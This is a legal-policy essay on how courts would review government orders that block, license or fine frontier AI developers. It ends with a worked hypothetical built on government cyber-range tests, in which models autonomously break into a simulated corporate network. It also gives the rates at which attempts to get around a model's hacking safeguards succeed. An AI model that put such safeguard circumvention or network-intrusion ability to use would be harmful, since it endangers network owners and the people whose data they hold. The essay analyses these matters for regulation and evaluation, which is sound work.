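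A company can still make two kinds of claim. One is that the agency plainly went beyond its powers. A Chinese textile company argued this in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), after the Commerce Department blacklisted it over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit refused to block the listing, holding that only an extreme legal error would be enough. In 2025 the Supreme Court further limited this kind of claim to agencies that act entirely outside their powers and against a specific prohibition. An agency's strained reading of the export laws would probably survive such a challenge.

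Constitutional claims are more promising, because courts read a statute as barring them only if Congress says so clearly. Anthropic could have argued that the order deprived it of its business without due process, using the principle in the later Hesai ruling. It could also have alleged retaliation. According to Just Security, it was unclear why the Department had singled out Anthropic among American developers, and some people suspected a link to the Pentagon's earlier designation. But the evidence would have been weaker than in the Pentagon case unless officials had again attacked the company's opinions in public.

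The outcome of a free-speech claim that did not depend on retaliation would be harder to predict. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether the First Amendment also protects a model's weights or the service of answering users' questions.

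Anthropic had not sued as of mid-June, according to Gizmodo, and the order ended before a court could have done much about it. That left the legal question open, so the Department can issue the same kind of order again.

### The "voluntary" framework

Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The order bars any mandatory licence or pre-clearance requirement, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. The institute, which favours free markets, argues that the export order then imposed such a requirement, with even less process.

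The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, similarly calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Their shared point is convincing because a developer that has just watched the government take a competitor's models offline will think carefully before refusing a request for early access.

Official pressure to cooperate is hard to challenge in court because an invitation to cooperate is not a final decision. If a company agrees to delay a model, it has made that decision itself, so there may be nothing for a judge to cancel.

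Courts sometimes treat official advice as a restriction that can be challenged. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The state called this advice, but the Supreme Court treated it as censorship because distributors reasonably took it as a threat, and police visits had followed. An AI developer could use the case if it could show a similar threat, but it would first have to persuade the court that releasing a model is speech.

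Outsiders know little about how the framework operates. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that federal agencies were sued over the framework's secrecy in September 2026. The group Protect Democracy had criticised the lack of detail about how the government tests models.

The White House has since gone further. Its SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A president needs authority from the Constitution or a statute to give orders to private companies. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills in 1952 because he had neither. If the deadline has no such legal basis, a developer that misses it breaks no law, although it might still worry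 about its government contracts.

### Powers that Congress never clearly granted

Under the major questions doctrine, courts also require clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims a major new power under an old statute.

The leading case on the major questions doctrine is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a little-used section of the Clean Air Act to move electricity generation from coal towards gas and renewables. The section's wording arguably allowed this, but the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that such a large change to the economy needed more than a plausible reading of the law. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Court applied the doctrine to a plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt. In February 2026, the Court ruled that an emergency-powers law did not let President Trump impose tariffs, and three of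 the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine.

An order about two models from one company is small by these standards. Gizmodo pointed out that the government could use the same justification to require licences across the whole industry. Such a requirement would look much more like the power plant case. The government could cite Justice Brett Kavanaugh's argument that the doctrine does not belong in national security and foreign policy, where Congress usually means to give the President flexibility. Because of the export laws' exemption, a developer would also have to raise the doctrine as part of a claim that the Department plainly exceeded its powers, which is hard to win.

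The doctrine is a more serious obstacle for a civilian agency that tries to regulate AI under an old consumer or communications law. Congress can remove the obstacle by passing a statute that explicitly gives the agency the power to regulate AI.

### Three bills in Congress

According to Hashim and colleagues, each of the three bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so a developer could face a federal order and a state lawsuit over the same model.

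The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed rules for challenging a decision. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* recounts, and Trahan has since revised it. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains how the July version would work:

1. The Commerce Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close. The order expires after 45 days.
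2. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.
3. Every order must give its reasons and say what the developer has to do to end it.
4. The developer can ask for a fast hearing inside the agency, where the Secretary has to justify the order.
5. After that, the developer can sue only in the federal district court in Washington.

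This procedure would prevent several of the mistakes that lost earlier cases. Officials would have to write down their reasons before the order took effect, which Hegseth did not do. One court would hear the whole case, whereas Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was split between courts. The bill also shifts the burden of proof at the hearing. In court, judges would probably apply the usual deferential test unless the final text set another one.

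The short deadlines would burden both developers and the government. Anthropic got its first injunction 23 days after Hegseth signed the formal determination, but Xiaomi needed 57 days, and by then a provisional order would have expired. A developer would therefore have to win quickly or comply with the order until it ended. The government would have to keep producing current evidence instead of relying on a single finding for years. Because AI changes so fast, temporary orders are probably better than a permanent ban, but an agency with few experts might struggle to rebuild its case every 90 days.

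Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Without such a requirement, an agency has to issue a ban to stop a release, and the company can sue at once. Under a licence system, delay hurts the developer, because the model stays unreleased until officials decide. The developer has to wait for a refusal or ask a judge to order a decision. US judges can order an agency to stop delaying unreasonably, but they tend to be patient with agencies doing difficult technical work.

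Licensing would also face the strongest free-speech objection if courts treated models as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films before cinemas could show them. The Court said a censor must prove that a film is unprotected, decide quickly, and get a prompt ruling from a judge. Legislators could write similar safeguards into an AI licensing law without much difficulty, whether or not the Constitution requires them.

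The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Jacobs says in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the act's emergency power would cover models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The act would also include civil penalties and due process for developers, according to the same document.

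Hashim and colleagues think the strongest of the three approaches is to put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards before release. An order based on a published standard should be easier to defend than one based on a prediction of catastrophe, because officials would only have to show that the model failed to meet the standard. Companies would challenge the standards themselves, and US courts have recently been much harder on new general rules than on decisions about one company. Congress would have expressly told the agency to set the standards, which would help, because agencies have won most such cases since *Loper Bright*.

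The draft's most ambitious provision would let the regulator impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" on companies. Courts would ask how officials measure that rate and why they chose a particular limit. Researchers have no agreed unit for capability, so a limit on inputs such as computing power, which the draft also allows, would be much easier to defend in court.

Hashim and colleagues argue that the draft's main weakness is its timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

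A new statute could also leave the government with less power than it has now. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers arguably makes it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. This criticism assumes that the government's present methods would hold up in court, which is doubtful.

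### Fines and the right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees a jury in many civil cases, which limits the fines federal agencies can impose themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, fined the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three for Jarkesy. It reasoned that a fine meant to punish fraud is the kind of remedy only courts of law could traditionally order, so the government had to prove its case to a jury.

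For two years it was unclear how many other agencies had the same problem. A case about the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, provided the answer. The FCC had ordered AT&T and Verizon to pay more than $100 million because outsiders could obtain their customers' location data. As Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026) explains, the companies went straight to appeals courts instead of waiting for the Justice Department to sue for the money. One court threw out a fine and another sided with the FCC.

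On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) calls the decision a significant sequel to *Jarkesy*. The ruling depends on the limited effect of the FCC's orders, since the companies did not have to pay until the government had sued and won before a jury, which would consider the evidence afresh. Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy’s Limit* points out that the statute expressly gave the companies the right to such a trial.

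Justice Clarence Thomas dissented because the FCC's orders stated that the companies had to pay. In his view, the majority punished them "for complying with a government order" that they honestly believed was binding. The Court did not decide whether that belief entitled them to a refund, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC’s Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026).

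A federal AI regulator could therefore announce a fine on its own, but collecting it could require a jury trial. A well-advised developer will now refuse to pay until the government sues. This would make US federal fines about as slow to collect as Irish ones, and jurors would have to follow expert arguments about how a model behaved. The jury requirement does not affect California and New York in the same way, because the Seventh Amendment does not bind the states and both states' AI laws already leave penalties to the courts.

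The right to a jury covers monetary penalties, so it does not extend to an order to stop releasing a model. In *Tull v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a property developer who had filled in wetlands was entitled to a jury on whether he was liable for fines, but that a judge alone could order him to restore the land. *Jarkesy* therefore weakens the threat of a fine much more than the power to suspend a model, and that power would matter most in an emergency.

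### Amazon and the recall order

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can already order companies to recall dangerous products, which is the kind of decision an AI safety regulator would make. Its case against Amazon concerned more than 400,000 items, including faulty carbon monoxide detectors, hairdryers without protection against electrocution, and children's sleepwear that broke flammability standards. Other companies had sold the items through Amazon, which stored and shipped them.

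The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) authorised a complaint against Amazon in July 2021. According to CPSC's *Amazon Ordered to Implement Notification and Refund Remedies*, an administrative judge ruled that Amazon had to act, both sides appealed to the commissioners, and in July 2024 the commissioners held Amazon legally responsible for the recall. They finalised the details in January 2025, and Amazon sued in the federal court in Maryland that March. It is unclear whether that court has ruled.

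The products' dangers were easy to demonstrate, but the CPSC still took three and a half years to finish its own procedure, and no outside judge had reviewed the case by then. The CPSC can act faster against an "imminently hazardous" product, but it has to ask a federal court for an order. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act first and defend the decision afterwards.

Amazon's lawsuit concerns who is responsible for the products more than whether they are dangerous. The law lets the CPSC give orders to a "distributor" but exempts companies that only store and deliver goods for others. According to Foley & Lardner's *The CPSC and Amazon*, the agency's position makes Amazon responsible for hazardous products sold through its fulfilment service. Since *Loper Bright*, the judge must decide what "distributor" means without deferring to the agency.

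AI laws could produce the same dispute. SB 53 covers companies that train models, so a cloud provider that only hosts another company's model could argue the law does not apply to it. So could a small firm that removes the safeguards from a model anyone can download. Legislators who want a regulator to have authority over these kinds of companies should name them in the statute, because a safety order is of little use if the law does not cover the company that can carry it out.

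Amazon (2025) also argues that the CPSC's structure is unconstitutional because the law protects the commissioners from dismissal by the President while they act as both prosecutor and judge. The three AI bills would largely avoid the dismissal argument by putting their regulators in the Commerce Department, whose Secretary the President can dismiss at any time.

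## A worked example: blocking a model on the strength of test results

No court has yet reviewed an order that blocks an AI model because of its test results. This example uses an imaginary order and real test results.

Suppose Congress passed a law that lets the Commerce Secretary block any AI model that presents "an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm". An American developer is about to release a model when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports that the model can break into company networks. Two days later the Secretary bars the release. The Secretary gives four pages of reasons, which rely on AISI's report alone and do not mention the developer's safeguards. The developer gets no warning, but has 30 days to ask the Secretary to reconsider.

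### What the tests found

The results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026. In reality, OpenAI had already released both models. Zero Energy is a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI gave each model a computer with access to the network but no login details. The model had to obtain the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research division. AISI told it nothing else and had not planted a way in.

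EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

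### Legal power and the definition of the risk

The Secretary would probably win on whether he has the legal power to block the model, because Congress plainly gave him that power in the imaginary law. Without that law, he would have to rely on a broad reading of an older one, and *West Virginia v. EPA*, the closest case, would favour the developer.

Government lawyers might also cite *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), a Supreme Court case about gun kits. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Update on VanDerStok "Deference"* (2025) argues that the ruling made it almost impossible to win a claim that an agency exceeded its powers, and that this cannot be reconciled with *Loper Bright*. The ruling probably would not matter here, because the gun case challenged a whole rule and this order concerns one company.

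The definition is harder. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites the view that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". AISI's results are good evidence of capability in that sense. But the law concerns risk, and the developer would argue that a model trained to refuse hacking requests will rarely try.

The closest cases are the two Anthropic rulings, in which similar laws led to opposite results because a few words differed. "Unreasonable risk" resembles the broader law because it does not require intent to harm, so this ground somewhat favours the regulator.

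A more precise definition would help, and OpenAI already has one for its "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is fairly close to the second description, though it was a simulation.

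While developing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. A developer that had written this about its own model would struggle to call the Secretary's concern unreasonable. But OpenAI responded by strengthening its safeguards and security, and the developer could say that this was the proper response.

### Whether the tests support a ban

The two sides would argue mostly about the conditions of the test, which Zorz lists:

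| Condition | The developer's argument | The regulator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against hacking were off | Customers would get a model that refuses most such requests | Attackers look for ways around safeguards, and a thief who stole the model could remove them |
| The network had automated protection but no security team | A team might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack | Many organisations have no such team |
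| A router fault let the models pose as machines inside the network | The test did not show a full break-in from outside | The models still had to defeat the hardened systems behind it |
| One Windows protection for passwords was off, and the software updates dated from before September 2026 | A well-run network would be harder to attack | Many networks are behind on updates |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Few companies have a network like it | Old systems and careless users make many real networks easier to attack |

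GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing that, so GPT-6.2 Astra is clearly good at breaking into Zero Energy. But all 12 runs were on the same network, so they are much weaker evidence about any other network and help the regulator less than they seem to.

The missing safeguards are the biggest gap. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one attempt in 12 worked on Astra. If attempts were independent, someone who tried eight times would have a roughly even chance of at least one success. But an attacker needs the model to keep cooperating for many hours, so one success might not be enough. OpenAI also ran these tests on its own product. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker,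 and said that a human steering the model could improve its results.

Both sides can cite research on AI testing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Others, including Miotti and Wasil, want developers to prove that their models are safe. If Congress adopted that rule, gaps in the evidence would count against the developer, as they did against TikTok in Ireland.

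*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that regulators who rely on benchmarks inherit their flaws, such as test questions that have leaked into a model's training data. This worry applies less to Zero Energy, which is new and has no planted solution to memorise. The developer could still quote the British government. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by its science department (DSIT) and cyber security agency (NCSC), acknowledges that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use.

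The closest cases are DJI's and WuXi's. In DJI's case, a single relevant article was enough to support the government's decision. In WuXi's, officials had misread the evidence, so it was not enough even though it ran to thousands of pages. If the Secretary justified the block by saying that the model had broken in from outside unaided, that would be a mistake like the one about WuXi's ownership. AISI disclosed the router fault, so officials could not say they had no way of knowing about it.

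Even without such a mistake, the order would probably fail because the Secretary's reasons do not address AISI's caveat that its results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on. A regulator may decide that safeguards are too unreliable to count on, but it has to say so when it makes the decision.

### Notice and milder measures

US courts decide how much of a hearing the Constitution requires by weighing the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra procedure, and the government's reasons for avoiding that procedure. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied this test in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). If it had been warned, the imaginary developer could have sent the Secretary its safeguard tests.

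The closest case is Hesai's, which favours the developer. The Secretary could answer that he had to act before the release because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. If the release were days away, this could justify a short freeze followed quickly by a hearing. It would not justify a 30-day wait for reconsideration of an open-ended ban. He could withhold the details of the attack from the public and still give them to the developer in confidence.

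Unlike the law that Lin applied, the imaginary law does not require the Secretary to consider less intrusive measures, but he would still have to consider obvious alternatives. In *State Farm*, the government lost partly because it scrapped the whole rule without considering one that required airbags alone. Here, the Secretary could have allowed release to vetted customers only, or required outside tests of the safeguards first. OpenAI already applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

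*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends asking, when choosing between these measures, whether each would be justified under every credible reading of the evidence. A ban is easy to justify if the safeguards fail often, but not if they work. A delay until an independent tester has checked them makes sense in either case.

The regulator's best precedent is the D.C. Circuit's ruling that Hegseth could make a "clean break" with Anthropic, but that ruling depended heavily on military needs. The developer would therefore probably win on this ground too, unless it planned to publish the model's weights. If it published them, users could remove the safeguards, and the regulator would lose most of its milder options.

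### Free speech

The developer would argue that a ban on release stops it from publishing and deprives users of a source of information. The Secretary would answer that he objects to what the model can do to a network, regardless of the opinions in its output.

The closest case is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market. The justices assumed that the law affected speech, but applied intermediate scrutiny, which is less demanding than the strictest test, because the government's concern about data collection had nothing to do with the content of the videos. They also accepted the prediction that China might use the app to collect Americans' data, without requiring proof that it had done so.

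This favours the regulator, but less than it first appears, because Congress named TikTok in the law, while here an official is acting under a general power. The intermediate test also forbids restricting much more speech than necessary. The order would stop the model from writing essays and answering medical questions because of one dangerous skill, so the failure to discuss milder measures would again hurt the Secretary's case.

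### Whether the order applies during the case

Anthropic's request to suspend its exclusion from Pentagon supply chains is the closest precedent. The D.C. Circuit thought the company's case raised difficult questions, but it denied the request because of the military's needs, without predicting who would win.

A safety regulator could not cite a war, but suspending its order would let the developer release the model to everyone, and a later ruling for the Secretary could not undo the release. The order would therefore probably stay in force. The developer would have a better chance if it showed a clear factual mistake, as WuXi did, or asked only to supply vetted customers while the case ran.

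So the developer would most likely win on the evidence and on notice, after months of being unable to sell the model. The court would then send the decision back to the Secretary, who could issue a better-explained order.

### The same order in the EU

The European Commission could not rely on AISI's report alone if it wanted the developer to reduce the risk, because the AI Act requires the Commission to do its own evaluation. It would have to test the model or appoint experts to do so, and would normally have to hear the developer first. These steps would slow the Commission down, but they would keep it from making the Secretary's main mistakes.

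The first dispute would be about timing. The Act lets the Commission restrict a model's availability on the market, but the developer could argue that this power does not cover a model that is not on the market yet. The Act does not clearly settle the question.

On the question of evidence, *Pfizer Animal Health* favours the Commission. The developer would rely on *Tetra Laval* and Intel's case, arguing that the Commission had left out relevant data about safeguards. The Commission would also have to explain why a restricted release was not enough. Free speech arguments would probably matter less than in the United States. The court would be unlikely to suspend the decision, since Pfizer did not get a suspension.

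### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the Secretary had waited for AISI to fix the router, add defenders and repeat the test against working safeguards. If the model still broke in regularly, he would probably win on the evidence, as the Pentagon did after it relisted Hesai on a fuller record.

More evidence can also help the developer. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model had a 39% success rate on hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". The Secretary would have to address both findings. If the model refused nearly everything with its safeguards on, he might have to drop the order.

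If the law let the Secretary block any model that succeeded in more than half of its runs on an official test network, ByteDance's case would become the closest comparison, and it favours the regulator. Officials would not have to prove that the risk was unreasonable, and general arguments about safeguards would carry little weight unless the law allowed exceptions.

The developer would challenge the test instead. The router fault would matter much more, because it might be the reason the model crossed the threshold. The 7.1% figure for Dell decided much of Intel's case in the same way. The threshold would also need frequent updating. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, two models had solved the much harder simulation. A threshold based on the April test might soon cover most new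 models.

**A hearing before the order** would remove the developer's due process claim and, if the Secretary responded to its proposals, probably most of its complaint about milder measures. Once the developer had submitted its refusal rates, the Secretary would also have to explain why he did not trust them. But a developer that kept its best evidence for court would probably be too late, as ByteDance was.

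**Hostile public statements.** If the Secretary had called the developer's leaders arrogant and "woke" online a week before the order, the developer would have a retaliation claim, and Lin's ruling would be the closest case. Officials may have a preference before they start their analysis, but Lin contrasted Hegseth's rushed paperwork with a case in which an agency had spent six weeks reconsidering a policy, long enough for the Supreme Court to consider the review genuine.

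The effect would depend on the tests. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the Secretary could prove that he would have acted anyway much more easily than Hegseth could. The order might survive the insults if the record were full, but if it were still the original four pages, a judge would have good reason to suspect that the tests were an excuse.

### How far judges should defer

The first argument for deferring to officials is that wrongly blocking a model is easier to reverse than wrongly releasing one. A developer whose model is wrongly blocked loses money and time, but can release the model later. If a dangerous model gets out, nobody can take back stolen data or delete every copy of its weights. Officials may also have to act before they can be sure, since models' cyber abilities improved greatly between April and December 2026 and a full court case can easily take longer than that.

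Judges are also poorly equipped to assess tests like Zero Energy. They cannot run the tests again, and would often be choosing between experts they don't fully understand. A speaker at a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Implications of Law, Policy, and Federal Agency Decision-Making* (2025) expected courts to keep deferring to the science behind agency decisions after *Loper Bright*. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), whose organisation supported the government in the Anthropic case, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty of relying on a supplier that keeps control over how the military may use its product. A regulator has a similar problem with a model that nobody can fully inspect.

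But officials make mistakes, including simple ones, and they made several in the cases against WuXi and Intel. Careful testers make them too, as AISI's router fault shows. If judges had accepted every national security claim, a misread percentage would have kept WuXi on the Pentagon's list.

Officials can also abuse the power to block a model. A safety finding is an attractive way to punish a company because it sounds neutral and the evidence is technical. Because judges could examine the record, they found out that Hegseth's announcement came before the analysis.

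Another risk is capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. An AI regulator would probably depend on the largest developers for access to models, for staff and for definitions of danger, such as OpenAI's. It could end up with rules that those companies can meet but newcomers cannot. Uneven testing could have a similar effect without any favouritism. All three models in AISI's first Zero Energy report came from OpenAI, although the institute expects to test other companies' models. An order against whichever developer was tested first could leave equally capable rivals on sale.

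Besides causing financial damage, wrongly blocking a model that is good at hacking could leave defenders with security flaws they would otherwise have found and fixed. The UK government has used advanced models to search its own public code for such flaws, according to DSIT and NCSC.

Under Bolinder's approach, the judge should decide independently what "unreasonable risk" covers and check strictly whether AISI found what the Secretary claims. The Secretary chooses how much risk to accept from imperfect safeguards, and the judge should uphold any reasonable choice.

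The reasons for deference also weaken with time. In the first weeks, the Secretary has little choice but to act on one report. Six months later he could have ordered better tests, and if he has not, the lack of evidence is partly his own fault. Expiring orders, like those in the FRONTIER Act, would help, but courts would need to check that each renewal rested on new evidence. Otherwise, an agency could keep a model off the market indefinitely by renewing its order on the basis of the same four-page report.
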